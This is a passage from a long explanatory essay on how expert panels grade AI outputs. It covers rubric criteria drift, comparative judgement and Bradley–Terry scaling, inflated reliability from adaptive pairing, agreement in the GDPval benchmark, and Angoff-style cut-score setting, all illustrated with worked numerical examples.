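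The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject the same share of good changes whether a person or a model wrote them. It also assumes that they never accept a bad one. A simple model shows how much this matters. Call a change good if the project's original review would have accepted it. Let *q* be the share of AI changes that are good, *s* the chance that a maintainer accepts a good one, and *f* the chance that a maintainer accepts a bad one. The acceptance rate is then

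A = q·s + (1 − q)·f

and solving for *q* gives

q = (A − f) / (s − f)

METR's adjustment is the case where *s* is 0.68 and *f* is 0. With an acceptance rate of 34%, other values give different answers:

| Chance of accepting a good AI change (*s*) | Chance of accepting a bad one (*f*) | Share of AI changes that are good (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 41% |
| 0.55 | 0 | 62% |
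| 0.55 | 0.10 | 53% |

*s* may be lower for AI code. Human contributors normally revise a change until reviewers accept it, while the models had one attempt, so even their good changes may have been closer to the borderline. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, as METR acknowledges. Both effects would make the adjusted rate too low. Any bad changes that maintainers accepted would make it too high, so the errors could largely cancel, as in the last row. METR can't estimate *f* because it included no human changes that the projects had originally rejected. Adding some would be an easy improvement.

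The baseline is also imprecise. With 47 changes, a 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 43% and 63%.

So "about half" is a rough figure, but the gap doesn't depend on the adjustment, because maintainers accepted AI changes that had passed the tests less often than they accepted the human changes. METR also tried a looser criterion, counting a change as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this criterion, so the adjustment was much smaller, and the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

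### Criteria that appear during grading

A project could turn some of its maintainers' objections into written rules. However, people who try to write down all their criteria before grading tend to run into a circle, which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named *criteria drift*. They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create automated checks. A model suggests criteria, the developer edits them and marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks. When nine developers tried it, they needed criteria in order to grade, but grading changed their criteria. Even those who graded some outputs first kept refining their criteria as they graded more, and went back to change earlier grades. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had seen. (Drift in severity is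 different: there a judge becomes stricter or more lenient while the criteria stay the same.)

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people judge outputs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a study of nine developers using one tool. Specialists with an established professional standard might discover far fewer new criteria by judging outputs.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five dietitians and five mathematics teachers. The experts read a prompt, such as a request for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI answers and revised or added to their criteria. Ten lay people and five language models did the same.

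Dietitians wrote many of their criteria before seeing any answers, including limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of fibre and protein. But they wrote slightly more criteria after reading the answers than before. Some of the later criteria addressed mistakes, as when a dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer had recommended them. Others covered matters the dietitians hadn't raised before. On average, they wrote no criteria about ease of understanding before reading the answers, and 4.2 afterwards. These look like Sadler's latent criteria, which surface only when an output makes them relevant.

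But the outputs may also have suggested new criteria to the experts. One answer began by stating whether a breakfast cereal was a good choice, and a dietitian then added a criterion requiring answers to do so right away. After reading the same answers, experts, lay people and models all wrote more criteria about features that the answers happened to have. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is criteria drift or overfitting, but their study can't settle the question because nobody spent the extra 15 minutes thinking about the prompt without seeing answers, and nobody tried the new criteria on a fresh set. A criterion is probably part of the experts' standard if it helps them explain their verdicts on new outputs, but probably not if it fits only the first three answers.

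METR's maintainers could also have changed their minds, because they could see up to six solutions to the same issue. Their acceptance rate showed no clear trend across waves of reviews (it rose 1.6 points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7). This is weak evidence of stability, since it is compatible with a fall of 28 points or a rise of 44 over five waves. An acceptance rate can also stay level while the reasons for rejection change.

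Practice alone doesn't guarantee better criteria or better use of them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds using written criteria. They became more familiar with the criteria, but not necessarily more accurate. They confused the criteria with one another, and tended to treat an answer as credible because it cited many sources, without checking whether the sources were real or relevant. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, adds that to turn a list of criteria drawn from outputs into a scoring rule, the user still has to compare outputs across score levels and find out which criteria separate a 3 from a 4.

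If criteria change during grading, graders may apply different standards to early and late outputs. Nagl describes a remedy based on the German legal principle that an examiner must apply the same standards to every script. When graders find a defect in the rubric, they issue a new version, record the change, and regrade earlier scripts on the criteria that changed. This takes time, but a panel can shorten the process by grading a varied pilot sample first.

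### What rubrics capture and what they miss

Experts can agree almost perfectly when a rubric consists of factual checks. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 200 professional tasks, such as producing a staffing workbook from charts and records. Three experts independently graded one AI deliverable for each of 50 tasks, and any two of them gave the same verdict on 99.8% of criteria. By comparison, the physicians who graded HealthBench agreed about 78% of the time.

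Singh and colleagues expected this, because the criteria specify things like a computed value and its tolerance, a required field or a formatting rule. The study also covered only the more heavily weighted criteria. The specialist who wrote each task had already spent three to eight hours solving it and deciding what a good deliverable should contain, so the three judges only had to check for those things. They gave no overall opinion of each deliverable, so their agreement can't show whether a client would accept a file that passes every check.

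Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, did look for what their rubrics missed. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and described what a successful follow-up must achieve. A model drafted rubrics from these descriptions, and the scientists corrected the drafts. Nine AI agents then attempted each study. To test the rubrics, scientists read three of the resulting papers, without knowing which agent wrote which, and answered three open questions. Lee and colleagues split the answers into separate criticisms and checked whether any rubric item addressed each one. If an item did, they checked whether the automated judge's verdict matched the scientist's.

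| What the scientists commented on | Criticisms | Rubric addressed the point | Automated judge agreed, where addressed | Addressed and agreed, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The last column follows from the two before it. For quality and impact, the rubrics addressed 55 of the 73 criticisms (75%) and the automated judge agreed on 35 of those, so the grading reproduced just under half of the scientists' criticisms. This estimate is rough, because the confidence interval for the 75% runs from 52% to 100%. No paper met all the scientists' conditions, so the perfect result in the first row shows that the rubrics can identify failures, but not that they would recognise a success.

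The automated grading missed two of the criticisms for different reasons. One scientist complained that a paper didn't tell a story or guide the reader through its findings, and no rubric item covered that. Another objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method. Two rubric items did cover this, but the automated judge gave both high marks because the paper made many comparisons with earlier methods. Applying the written criterion still took a scientist's sense of what counts as a motivation.

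A rubric can also include the right criteria but combine them badly. Nagl describes a Polish study by Karp and colleagues on the exam for a public-procurement appeals board. An automated judge, given the examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

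Adding up points makes such results possible. An average MKA task has about 71 criteria with weights from 1 to 5, which sum to roughly 187. A deliverable that fails only one criterion of the highest weight still scores 97%. A reply to the woman with the tight chest could likewise earn points for empathy, clarity and breathing advice without mentioning urgent care.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined weights more directly in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. They took 60 expert-written rubrics and had an "expert panel" of five personas, all played by GPT-5.5, vote on whether each criterion was essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, the criteria the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. A mismatch could mean that the model misjudged the task and the human author was right.

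The ten rubrics may also be the low end of ordinary variation rather than a distinct defective group. The correlation between weights and votes averaged only 0.20, and the reported test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 0.30. A normal distribution with those values would have about a quarter of rubrics below zero, close to the 21% that Aich and colleagues found. The result is a good reason to ask a human panel to check a rubric's weights, but it is weak evidence that experts often get the weights backwards.

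### Recovering criteria from comments

Experts often leave comments on drafts without writing a rubric, and those comments may reveal their criteria. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a model infer a rubric from past comments, use it to predict comments on other passages, and revise it where the predictions were wrong. After ten rounds, they tested the best version on new documents. The model that predicted the comments also scored, from 0 to 10, how well each prediction matched the original comment. Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric and 4.93 with the refined one.

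Most of that gain came from synthetic data. In seven of the tasks, a model had written the "expert" comments from existing rubrics, so the method was recovering criteria that someone had already written down. The average gain on these tasks was about 2.4 points. With real comments, the score rose from 7.98 to 8.71 on student essays and from 3.00 to 3.42 on research proposals. The gain on research proposals is within the variation between repeated runs.

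The test also left out the skill of noticing which passages need a comment, because Yoshida and colleagues told the model which passages the expert had commented on. That may be the hardest part of the expert's skill to write down. Still, the learned rubric for research proposals grew from five items to nine and became more specific, adding for example that a literature review should compare papers and not just list them. An expert could review such a draft in minutes, which is easier than writing a rubric from scratch.

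### Agreement against coverage

Making criteria narrower usually helps judges agree, but it can remove part of what they were supposed to judge. Nagl cites a German law exam on which a written point scheme reduced the spread between graders from 5.25 to 2.94 points on an 18-point scale. The same review warns that coarser labels raise agreement partly by discarding information. Two judges who can only say whether a reply has a disclaimer will agree more often than two who rate how well the reply handles its limits, but they can't record that a disclaimer is useless.

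A standard result from test theory shows when the exchange is worthwhile. If judges' errors are random, then

correlation of score with quality = √reliability × overlap

where *overlap* is the correlation that the scores would have with quality if they contained no random error. Suppose a checklist has a reliability of 0.99 but an overlap of only 0.6, because it leaves out much of what matters. Its scores correlate 0.60 with quality. An expert giving an overall grade might have the law professors' reliability of 0.58 and an overlap of 0.9, for a correlation of 0.69. Averaging four such experts raises the reliability to 0.85 and the correlation to 0.83. Adding judges to the checklist achieves almost nothing, because its low overlap limits it to 0.60. If the checklist's overlap were also 0.9, it would beat the four experts, at 0.90.

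The overlaps in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. Lee and colleagues used a rough method, which is to let experts criticise outputs freely and then count how many of their points the rubric covers. But they relied on each paper's own author, so a missing point counts as a gap in the rubric whether it reflects one scientist's personal taste or a shared standard. Having several experts criticise the same outputs independently, as Amabile's judges would, could separate the two. A point that several of them raise without prompting probably belongs in the rubric.

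Lee and colleagues use rubrics only for necessary conditions and leave scientific merit to expert reviewers. Nagl suggests that a legal rubric could also reserve a small share of the points, perhaps a tenth, for an overall judgment or a sound but unforeseen solution, if the grader gives a written reason. Losing a tenth of the points isn't enough to fail an answer with a fatal error, so a rubric also needs a list of errors that fail an answer whatever its total. For the woman with the tight chest, one such error would be failing to mention urgent care. That list will have gaps too, so judges need a way to flag a dangerous output that no rule covers.

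## Is comparing outputs more reliable than scoring them?

Experts can also grade without a rubric by using *comparative judgement*. An expert reads two pieces of work and says which is better, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. A physician may hesitate between a 3 and a 4 for the reply about the tight chest, but see at once that it is better than another chatbot's reply to the same question. The method suits implicit standards because nobody has to define quality first. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, cite uses ranging from measuring students' conceptual understanding to estimating the value of cabinet posts in Brazil.

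### How choices become a scale

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the method in 1927. In his model, the same work seems slightly better or worse each time someone looks at it, so a judge sometimes prefers the weaker of two works. This happens more often when the two are closer in quality. The share of judges who choose one work over another therefore indicates how far apart the two are in quality.

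Most researchers now use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a score and predicts the choices from the scores. If outputs A and B have scores *a* and *b*, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Equivalently, the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins is *a* − *b*. Suppose 15 physicians compare three replies, two at a time:

| Pair | Result | Odds | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
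| A against B | 10 to 5 | 2 to 1 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| B against C | 10 to 5 | 2 to 1 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| A against C | 12 to 3 | 4 to 1 | ln 4 = 1.39 |

The first two gaps add up to the third, so scores of 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C reproduce all the results. Real results usually fit less neatly. If A had beaten C only 9 to 6, no set of scores would fit every pair, and fitting the model would instead match each output's total number of wins, giving scores of 0.37, 0 and −0.37. These scores predict that A beats B 8.9 times and C 10.1 times. The total matches A's actual 19 wins, but the actual split is 10 and 9.

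The scores are also uncertain. Based on the results in the table, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between A and B runs from about −0.2 to 1.6, so 45 comparisons of three replies don't firmly establish that A is better than B.

### Why severity cancels and pattern disagreement doesn't

Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, explain that it doesn't matter where a judge would place either work on an absolute scale, only which one the judge thinks is better. The statistical model of a score introduced earlier makes this precise. If judge *j* were to score outputs 1 and 2, the difference between the scores would be

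x_1j − x_2j = (r_1 − r_2) + (rc_1j − rc_2j) + (e_1j − e_2j)

A judge's severity, c_j, cancels out when the judge compares two outputs, because it is part of both scores. Bunching scores together also stops mattering, because a choice records only the order. Pattern disagreement, rc, remains. Asking the three psychiatrists to compare replies would have removed the 1.69-point gap between judges A and C on boundaries. But if they had to choose between a reply with a referral but no disclaimer and one with a disclaimer but no referral, A would probably still have chosen the first and C the second.

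When outputs are paired at random, the differences in quality and in noise each have twice the variance that quality and noise have in a single score, so real differences are no larger relative to the noise. Comparing helps by cancelling each judge's severity, so it helps most where severity causes much of the disagreement. In HealthBench, severity accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in physicians' grades, which leaves little to gain.

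The scale can also hide disagreement about which replies are better. Suppose one physician ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each reply wins three of its six comparisons, so the model gives all three the same score. It might do the same if the physicians had found the replies equally good and guessed.

With more data, the model can flag judges whose choices it predicts badly, which researchers call *misfit*. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, dropped one of their 15 judges from the comparisons for this reason. Dropping a judge is sensible if the judge was careless. But if most of the panel shares psychiatrist A's standard, C could be the misfit, and dropping C would raise the reliability by discarding a considered opinion.

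### The dispute over adaptive pairing

Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical. Whitehouse and Pollitt had 564 geography essays, which form 158,766 pairs. They used *adaptive comparative judgement*, in which software chooses pairs based on earlier results. The software paired essays at random at first, then matched essays with equal numbers of wins, and from the fourth round on matched essays with similar estimated scores. This avoids wasting judges' time on pairs where the answer is obvious. After 23 teachers and examiners had made about 150 comparisons each, the reported reliability was 0.97. Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, wrote that the method can generate "extremely reliable results".

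The reliability in question is *scale separation reliability*, which researchers calculate from the scores themselves:

reliability = (V − E) / V

The formula (V − E)/V estimates how much of the spread in the scores is real, where V is the variance of the estimated scores and E is the average of their squared standard errors. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, found by simulation that adaptive pairing can push this estimate above 0.8 even when the choices are random.

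To see how, imagine that all the essays are equally good and the judges pick winners by coin toss. Some essays win their first few comparisons by luck. With random pairing, they then face average opponents and win about half the time, which pulls their scores back towards the middle. With adaptive pairing, they face other lucky essays and still win about half the time, but their scores stay high because their opponents have high estimated scores. V remains large while E shrinks with every comparison, so the formula counts the leftover luck as real differences in quality.

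The same thing happened with real judges. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) reanalysed two exercises in which examiners had compared the same 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. The reported reliability was 0.97 for adaptive pairing and 0.72 for random pairing, yet the scores from random pairing predicted the pupils' other English results slightly better. The researchers who ran the exercises had also collected judgements on every possible pair in a subset of the essays, and they used these to adjust the adaptive figure down to 0.84.

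*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) says that the tournament-style rounds can also inflate reliability. It says these concerns led one company, Digital Assess, to make its pairing less adaptive, and the largest platform, No More Marking, to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme.

### How many comparisons a scale needs

A meta-analysis of 49 assessments by Verhavert and colleagues, as summarised by Kinnear and colleagues, found that each piece of work must appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. Each comparison involves two pieces, so comparing 100 outputs 10 times each takes 500 comparisons.

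Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, about a quarter of them from outside education, and concluded that ten comparisons per piece of work are generally enough. Some researchers count the comparisons each piece appears in, while others divide the total number of comparisons by the number of pieces, which gives half that figure. A panel that collects ten times as many comparisons as it has outputs meets the recommendation on either count, because each output then appears in about 20 comparisons.

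Kinnear and colleagues also checked the reliability formula against a more direct test. They randomly split each set's judges into two groups, built a scale from each group's choices and correlated the two scales. Among the sets without adaptive pairing, when the formula put the reliability of one group's scale above 0.8, the correlation was above 0.7 in 32 of 35 cases. They therefore recommend aiming for 0.8 on the formula rather than the usual 0.7. One set with a reliability of 0.76, judged by nine novices, had a correlation of only 0.26 between the two groups.

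### Is the comparison itself the reason it works?

Benton and Gallacher suspected that comparative judgement works well because it collects many judgements of each essay and combines them with a statistical model. Ordinary marking usually does neither. To test this, they took marks that 17 examiners had given the 150 essays separately and turned them into artificial comparisons. If an examiner had given one essay 25 marks and another 22, the first counted as the winner. They then fitted the same model to these comparisons as to the real ones.

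The artificial comparisons worked just as well. Their scores correlated at 0.65 with the pupils' English Literature results, against 0.61 for real comparisons with random pairing. A single examiner's marks correlated at 0.54, or 0.58 after adjusting for differences in how examiners used the scale. So about half the apparent advantage of comparing over single marking came from removing these differences, which a statistician can also do with ordinary marks.

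Comparing two essays took 3.5 minutes, and marking one took roughly 7. But each essay appeared in about 13 comparisons, so comparing them all took as long as having three examiners mark every essay. The comparisons predicted other results only about as well as marks from two examiners.

Walland and Benton looked for a faster way to collect several judgements. In their *levels-only* method, examiners gave each essay two scores, one from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and one from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. They compared this method with pairwise comparison, with ranking essays in packs of ten, and with the usual detailed mark scheme.

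| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with marks on a similar essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed mark scheme | 1 | 149 | not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels-only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Ranking packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Pairwise comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairwise comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Three quick scores per essay did as well as ten comparisons in about half the time. The methods used different sets of essays, the reliabilities aren't strictly comparable, and the differences in correlation between the three new methods weren't statistically significant. Still, both studies suggest that a panel with an hour per output may do better by collecting several brief scores and correcting for each judge's severity than by switching to comparisons.

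Another difficulty is that chatbots answer thousands of different questions, whereas the pupils all answered the same question or a close alternative. A common scale requires a chain of comparisons linking every output to every other. If physicians compare only replies to the same question, no chain links a reply about a tight chest to one about a headache, so the two can't share a scale. Developers can avoid this by ranking AI models instead of single outputs, counting how often each model wins across many tasks.

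### What 71% agreement means in GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI deliverables, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks, with a human professional's work on the same task. The tasks come from 44 occupations, and the graders work in the same occupation as the task they grade. They saw the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded every attempt.

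The blinding was imperfect because experts could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, on a measure that allows for ties. A verdict counts as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them. If one expert says the model won and the other calls a tie, they get half credit. Very different sets of verdicts can therefore produce the same 71%:

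| Same verdict | One expert calls a tie | Opposite verdicts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0% | 29% | 71% |
| 50% | 42% | 8% | 71% |
| 42% | 58% | 0% | 71% |

Without ties, 71% agreement would mean that two experts reached opposite conclusions 29% of the time. If ties were allowed, opposite conclusions could have been far less common, but in that case the experts also gave the same verdict less than 71% of the time.

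Ties also raise the agreement expected by chance. Two experts who each pick a winner at random agree 50% of the time, so 71% agreement is equivalent to a kappa of 0.42. If they choose at random among a win, a loss and a tie, they score 56%, and the equivalent kappa is 0.35. Both values are close to the rough estimate of 0.37 for physicians applying HealthBench's criteria. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but these figures provide no evidence that experts agree much more when they compare outputs than when they score them.

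Patwardhan and colleagues left out kappa and alpha because, they explain, these apply less directly to ordered verdicts. But weighted kappa and the ordinal version of alpha are designed for ordered verdicts, and correcting for chance would have been useful. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, which the paper attributes to their work being easier to tell from a professional's. Chance also contributes to that agreement. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work only 12.5% of the time, and if ties weren't possible, two experts who picked it at random that often would agree on 78% of deliverables.

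Agreement also depends on how close the two pieces of work are in quality. In the example with three replies, a physician prefers A to B with probability 2/3, so two physicians agree (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 56% of the time. For A and C, which are further apart, they agree 68% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, each expert would need to choose the better work with probability 0.82 to reach 71% agreement without ties. A majority of three such experts would choose it 92% of the time if their errors were independent and they agreed on what "better" means.

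### Better is not the same as good enough

Adding the same number to every Bradley–Terry score doesn't change any of the predicted choices. The physicians' choices would therefore produce the same scores whether the three replies were all excellent or all dangerous. This matters little to a developer who is comparing two models or training a reward model on preferences. But a developer can't use comparisons alone to decide whether an output is safe to release.

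Comparing a model's work with a human's doesn't show whether either is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was when it had lost to a human's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", so much of the losing work was usable. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with roughly 3% "catastrophic", and in 23% the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. A winning deliverable could also be unusable if the human's was worse.

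*Anchor outputs*, whose standing is already known, can give the scale a fixed point. Suppose a panel has agreed that a certain reply is barely safe enough, and physicians compare it with the three replies in the example. If it scores 0.3, only A ranks above it, whereas all three do if it scores −1. Exam boards do something similar when they carry a standard from one version of an exam to another. *How are standard maintaining activities based on comparative judgement affected by mismarking* describes how judges compare several hundred pairs of scripts, one from each version, and how a regression on their choices estimates how much harder one version was.

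A panel usually needs several anchors with different strengths and weaknesses. If the only anchor has a referral and no disclaimer, psychiatrists with different standards will disagree about which new replies are better than it. Someone also has to decide that the anchors are safe enough. That is an absolute judgement, like setting any cut score, so the panel's severity still affects it. A strict panel will choose better replies as its borderline anchors than a lenient panel would, and fewer outputs will pass.

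## How do panels decide what is good enough?

Whether a panel scores outputs or compares them, someone has to decide which ones are good enough. Exam boards make the same decision about candidates through *standard setting*. A panel judges the questions or the candidates' work, and the board calculates a cut score from those judgments. Zieky and Perie stress in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that even a perfectly trained panel would not discover a "true" cut score, because there isn't one. The cut score reflects the judges' opinions about how much is enough, and it is only a recommendation, which the body responsible for the exam can adopt or adjust.

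### The Angoff method

The best-known method is named after Angoff, who described it in *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (1971) but credited the idea to a colleague, Ledyard Tucker. The judges imagine a *borderline candidate*, someone who only just deserves to pass, and estimate that person's chance of success on each question. They don't need to see any candidate's work.

Suppose a medical school asks its students to write a reply to the woman with the tight chest, and awards one mark for each of five criteria. To set the pass mark, three physicians first agree on a description of a borderline student, perhaps one who recognises an emergency but explains it poorly. Each physician then works alone and estimates the chance that such a student would earn each mark. A physician who finds probabilities awkward can imagine 100 borderline students and estimate how many would earn it.

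| Criterion | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to seek urgent care | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Lists the warning signs | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Asks about heart disease | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Explains why anxiety can't be assumed | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Uses plain language | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Total | 3.20 | 3.80 | 2.90 | 3.30 |

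The cut score is the sum of the averages. In the notation of Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*,

C = Σ_i p̄_i, where p̄_i = (1/J) Σ_j p_ij

Here p_ij is judge *j*'s estimate for criterion *i*, and J is the number of judges. Averaging the judges' totals gives the same result, 3.3.

Most panels then discuss their estimates and make new ones. Zieky and Perie suggest moving on if the estimates for a question lie within about ten percentage points of each other. Otherwise, a judge with one of the highest estimates and a judge with one of the lowest explain their reasons, and everyone may revise without having to agree. In the example, only the heart disease criterion needs discussion. B assumed that the course drills students to ask the question about heart disease, but A and C have seen weak students forget. B lowers the estimate from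 0.80 to 0.50, so the average for that criterion falls to 0.40 and the cut score to 3.2.

A student can't score 3.2, so the school has to either round the pass mark down to 3 or set it at 4, the lowest mark that reaches the cut score. On a five-mark test, this choice matters far more than the discussion did, though it would hardly matter on a test with 100 questions.

The cut score is the mark that a borderline student would get on average, so about half of such students will fail by bad luck. A board that considers this unfair can lower it. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, Kassab, Shadan and colleagues studied an exam for which ten medical teachers in the United Arab Emirates set a cut score of 69%. Before deciding who passed, the researchers subtracted one *standard error of measurement*, the typical size of the random error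 in a student's score. For a safety test, where passing bad work is usually the worse mistake, the same reasoning would justify adding one standard error instead.

The estimates also depend on how judges understand the question. They may predict what a borderline student *would* do or decide what a student *should* do. Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017), in *Angoff anchor statements*, found that published studies describe the imagined candidate as minimally "acceptable", "competent", "proficient" or "qualified". They argue that judges should ignore how hard a question is and decide how much every candidate must achieve. In the example, the physicians predict that 40% of borderline students would ask about heart disease. If they all thought that every doctor must ask, they would put 1.00, and the cut score would rise from 3.2 to 3.8.

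Zieky and Perie think judges can't separate the two questions completely, because people's expectations always depend on what they have seen others do. For example, nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes. Zieky and Perie recommend showing judges real results between rounds, so that they all start from the same facts.

### Methods that use whole pieces of work

Several other methods change what the judges look at.

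| Method | What the judges do | Cut score |
|---|---|---|
| Ebel | Sort questions by difficulty and importance into 12 groups, then estimate the borderline candidate's success rate in each group | Expected total mark |
| Bookmark | Go through the questions from easiest to hardest, and stop where the borderline candidate's chance of success falls below about two thirds | Score matching that level of ability |
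| Hofstee | State the lowest and highest acceptable cut scores and failure rates | A score that satisfies both ranges, given the actual results |
| Borderline group | Pick out real candidates who are borderline | Median score of that group |
| Contrasting groups | Sort real candidates into qualified and unqualified | Score at which half are qualified |
| Body of Work | Sort candidates' complete sets of answers into levels | Score that best separates the levels |

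Contrasting groups and Body of Work suit long, open-ended outputs best. Judges read a finished legal memo or research report and decide whether it is good enough, which is close to what they do at work. Zieky and Perie recommend the contrasting groups method whenever judges can see samples of the work. The method also lets organisers estimate how many outputs each possible cut score would wrongly pass or fail.

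Body of Work usually has three rounds. Judges first practise on five to eight pieces and discuss them. Then, without knowing the scores, they sort about 30 pieces that cover the whole score range. In Zieky and Perie's example, all the judges placed work with fewer than 46 points in the lower level and work with 61 to 71 points in the next, but they split over work in between. The cut score must therefore lie from 46 to 60, and the judges sort another 20 to 30 pieces from that range to locate it.

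This adds up to between 55 and 68 pieces for each judge, which may take an afternoon if the pieces are chatbot replies. The professionals who graded OpenAI's GDPval benchmark needed more than an hour for each comparison. At an hour per deliverable, a Body of Work exercise would take each judge well over a week. A developer could shorten the exercise by starting with fewer pieces and choosing the later ones more carefully.

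The other methods are less suitable. Bookmark requires data on the difficulty of every question, which rarely exist when each prompt has its own rubric. Ebel's importance categories could help a panel decide which criteria are essential, but the judges still have to estimate success rates. Hofstee's method is risky for safety, because a panel that agrees in advance to fail no more than 30% of outputs may have to pass dangerous ones. The borderline group method works if judges can recognise borderline outputs, and it requires nothing else from them.

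### Can judges estimate the probabilities?

The main criticism of the Angoff method is that it requires judgments people can't make. The dispute was sharpest over the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of US school pupils and reports how many reach levels called Basic, Proficient and Advanced. The assessment's governing board started setting these levels in 1990. According to the National Academies' *Setting Achievement Levels* (2017), a panel of the National Academy of Education concluded in 1993 that the Angoff procedure was "fundamentally flawed" because it depends on judgments that are almost impossible to make.

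The National Research Council's *Setting Reasonable and Useful Performance Standards* (1999) reached the same verdict about the board's whole process, for three reasons. First, the results weren't believable, since far fewer pupils reached the Advanced level than other evidence, such as the number taking university-level courses at school, suggested. Second, the cut scores depended on the type and difficulty of the questions. Panels set higher standards for written answers than for multiple-choice questions. Third, research had found that judges estimate probabilities badly, especially for borderline pupils.

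In *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake (1998) asked 26 teachers to estimate how their own 724 pupils would do on a 50-question science test. The teachers were not very accurate about the pupils as a whole, and were worse about the borderline ones. Since they taught these pupils, unfamiliarity with them probably doesn't explain the errors.

In more recent data, judges could roughly tell hard questions from easy ones but underestimated how much difficulty varied. Wyse (2018), in *Rounding in Angoff Ratings*, studied four panels of 9 to 12 judges who set cut scores for medical imaging exams. For each question, Wyse compared the panel's average estimate with the success rate that a statistical model predicted for a candidate exactly at the panel's cut score. The two correlated at 0.54 to 0.77, but the predicted success rates varied two to three times as much as the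 estimates. These figures imply that when a question was 10 percentage points harder for borderline candidates, the judges lowered their estimate by only 2 to 4 points on average.

How much this matters depends on the mix of questions. Suppose borderline candidates would get 90% on each of ten easy questions and 30% on each of ten hard ones, but the judges estimate 75% and 45%. A test of only the easy questions gets a cut score of 7.5 when it should be 9. A test of only the hard ones gets 4.5 when it should be 3. A test with all 20 questions gets the correct cut score of 12, because the errors cancel. This tendency could help explain why the national assessment's cut scores changed with the difficulty of the questions.

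Wyse's comparison can't show whether the panels' cut scores were too high or too low overall, because it starts from each panel's own cut score. The National Research Council was worried about error in the overall cut score. If judges round a 95% chance up to certainty on each of 100 questions, they raise the cut score by five marks.

Mark Reckase, who had helped to run the national assessment's panels, defended the method by pointing out that people do complex tasks every day. He argued that complexity determines how much training judges need, and that these judges had been well trained and were confident they had done the job well. But confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, and the judges who set the 1996 science levels for 13- and 14-year-olds said they doubted that they agreed on what the levels meant. The governing board then replaced most of the science cut scores with its own and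 asked educators to describe what pupils at the new levels could do. The published levels therefore described what pupils knew rather than what they should know.

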